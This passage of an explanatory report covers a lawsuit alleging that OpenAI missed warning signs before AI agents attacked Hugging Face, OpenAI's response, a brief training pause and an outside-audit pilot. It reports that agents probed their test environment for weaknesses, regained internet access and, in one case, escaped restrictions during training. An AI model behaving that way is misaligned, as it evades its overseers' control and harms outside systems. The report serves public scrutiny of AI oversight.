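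The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents that were searching for weaknesses in their test environment. Staff thought this was part of an evaluation of the agents' abilities and let the tests continue. After a service failure on July 4, OpenAI repaired the system and restarted the tests three days later, but by July 9 the agents had regained access to the internet. If this account is accurate, OpenAI detected the behavior but misread it, and its repair didn't fix the underlying problem.

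OpenAI disputes the claim that it systematically neglected safety. According to Inc. Russia, the company says it investigated the Hugging Face attack in detail, published a technical report, and added stronger monitoring and a round-the-clock response team. It also argues that all major developers face similar risks. A spokesman made the same point in Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, which also reports the lawsuit's claim that OpenAI didn't detect the attack itself. As of the November reports, no court had ruled on these allegations.

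Even after a known incident, a pause can start late and be short. An agent escaped its restrictions during training on September 20. Five days later, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. Infobae reports that, according to the lawsuit, the pause lasted only five days and work had resumed by October 1. Outsiders can't tell from the length of a pause whether the company fixed the cause. They would need evidence about what changed.

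OpenAI has since announced a pilot program that gives four outside organizations access to internal systems. According to Inc. Russia, researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce will be able to examine experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Their work could reveal failures that OpenAI's own staff miss or misread. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons, so an incident outside the agreed sample could still go unnoticed.
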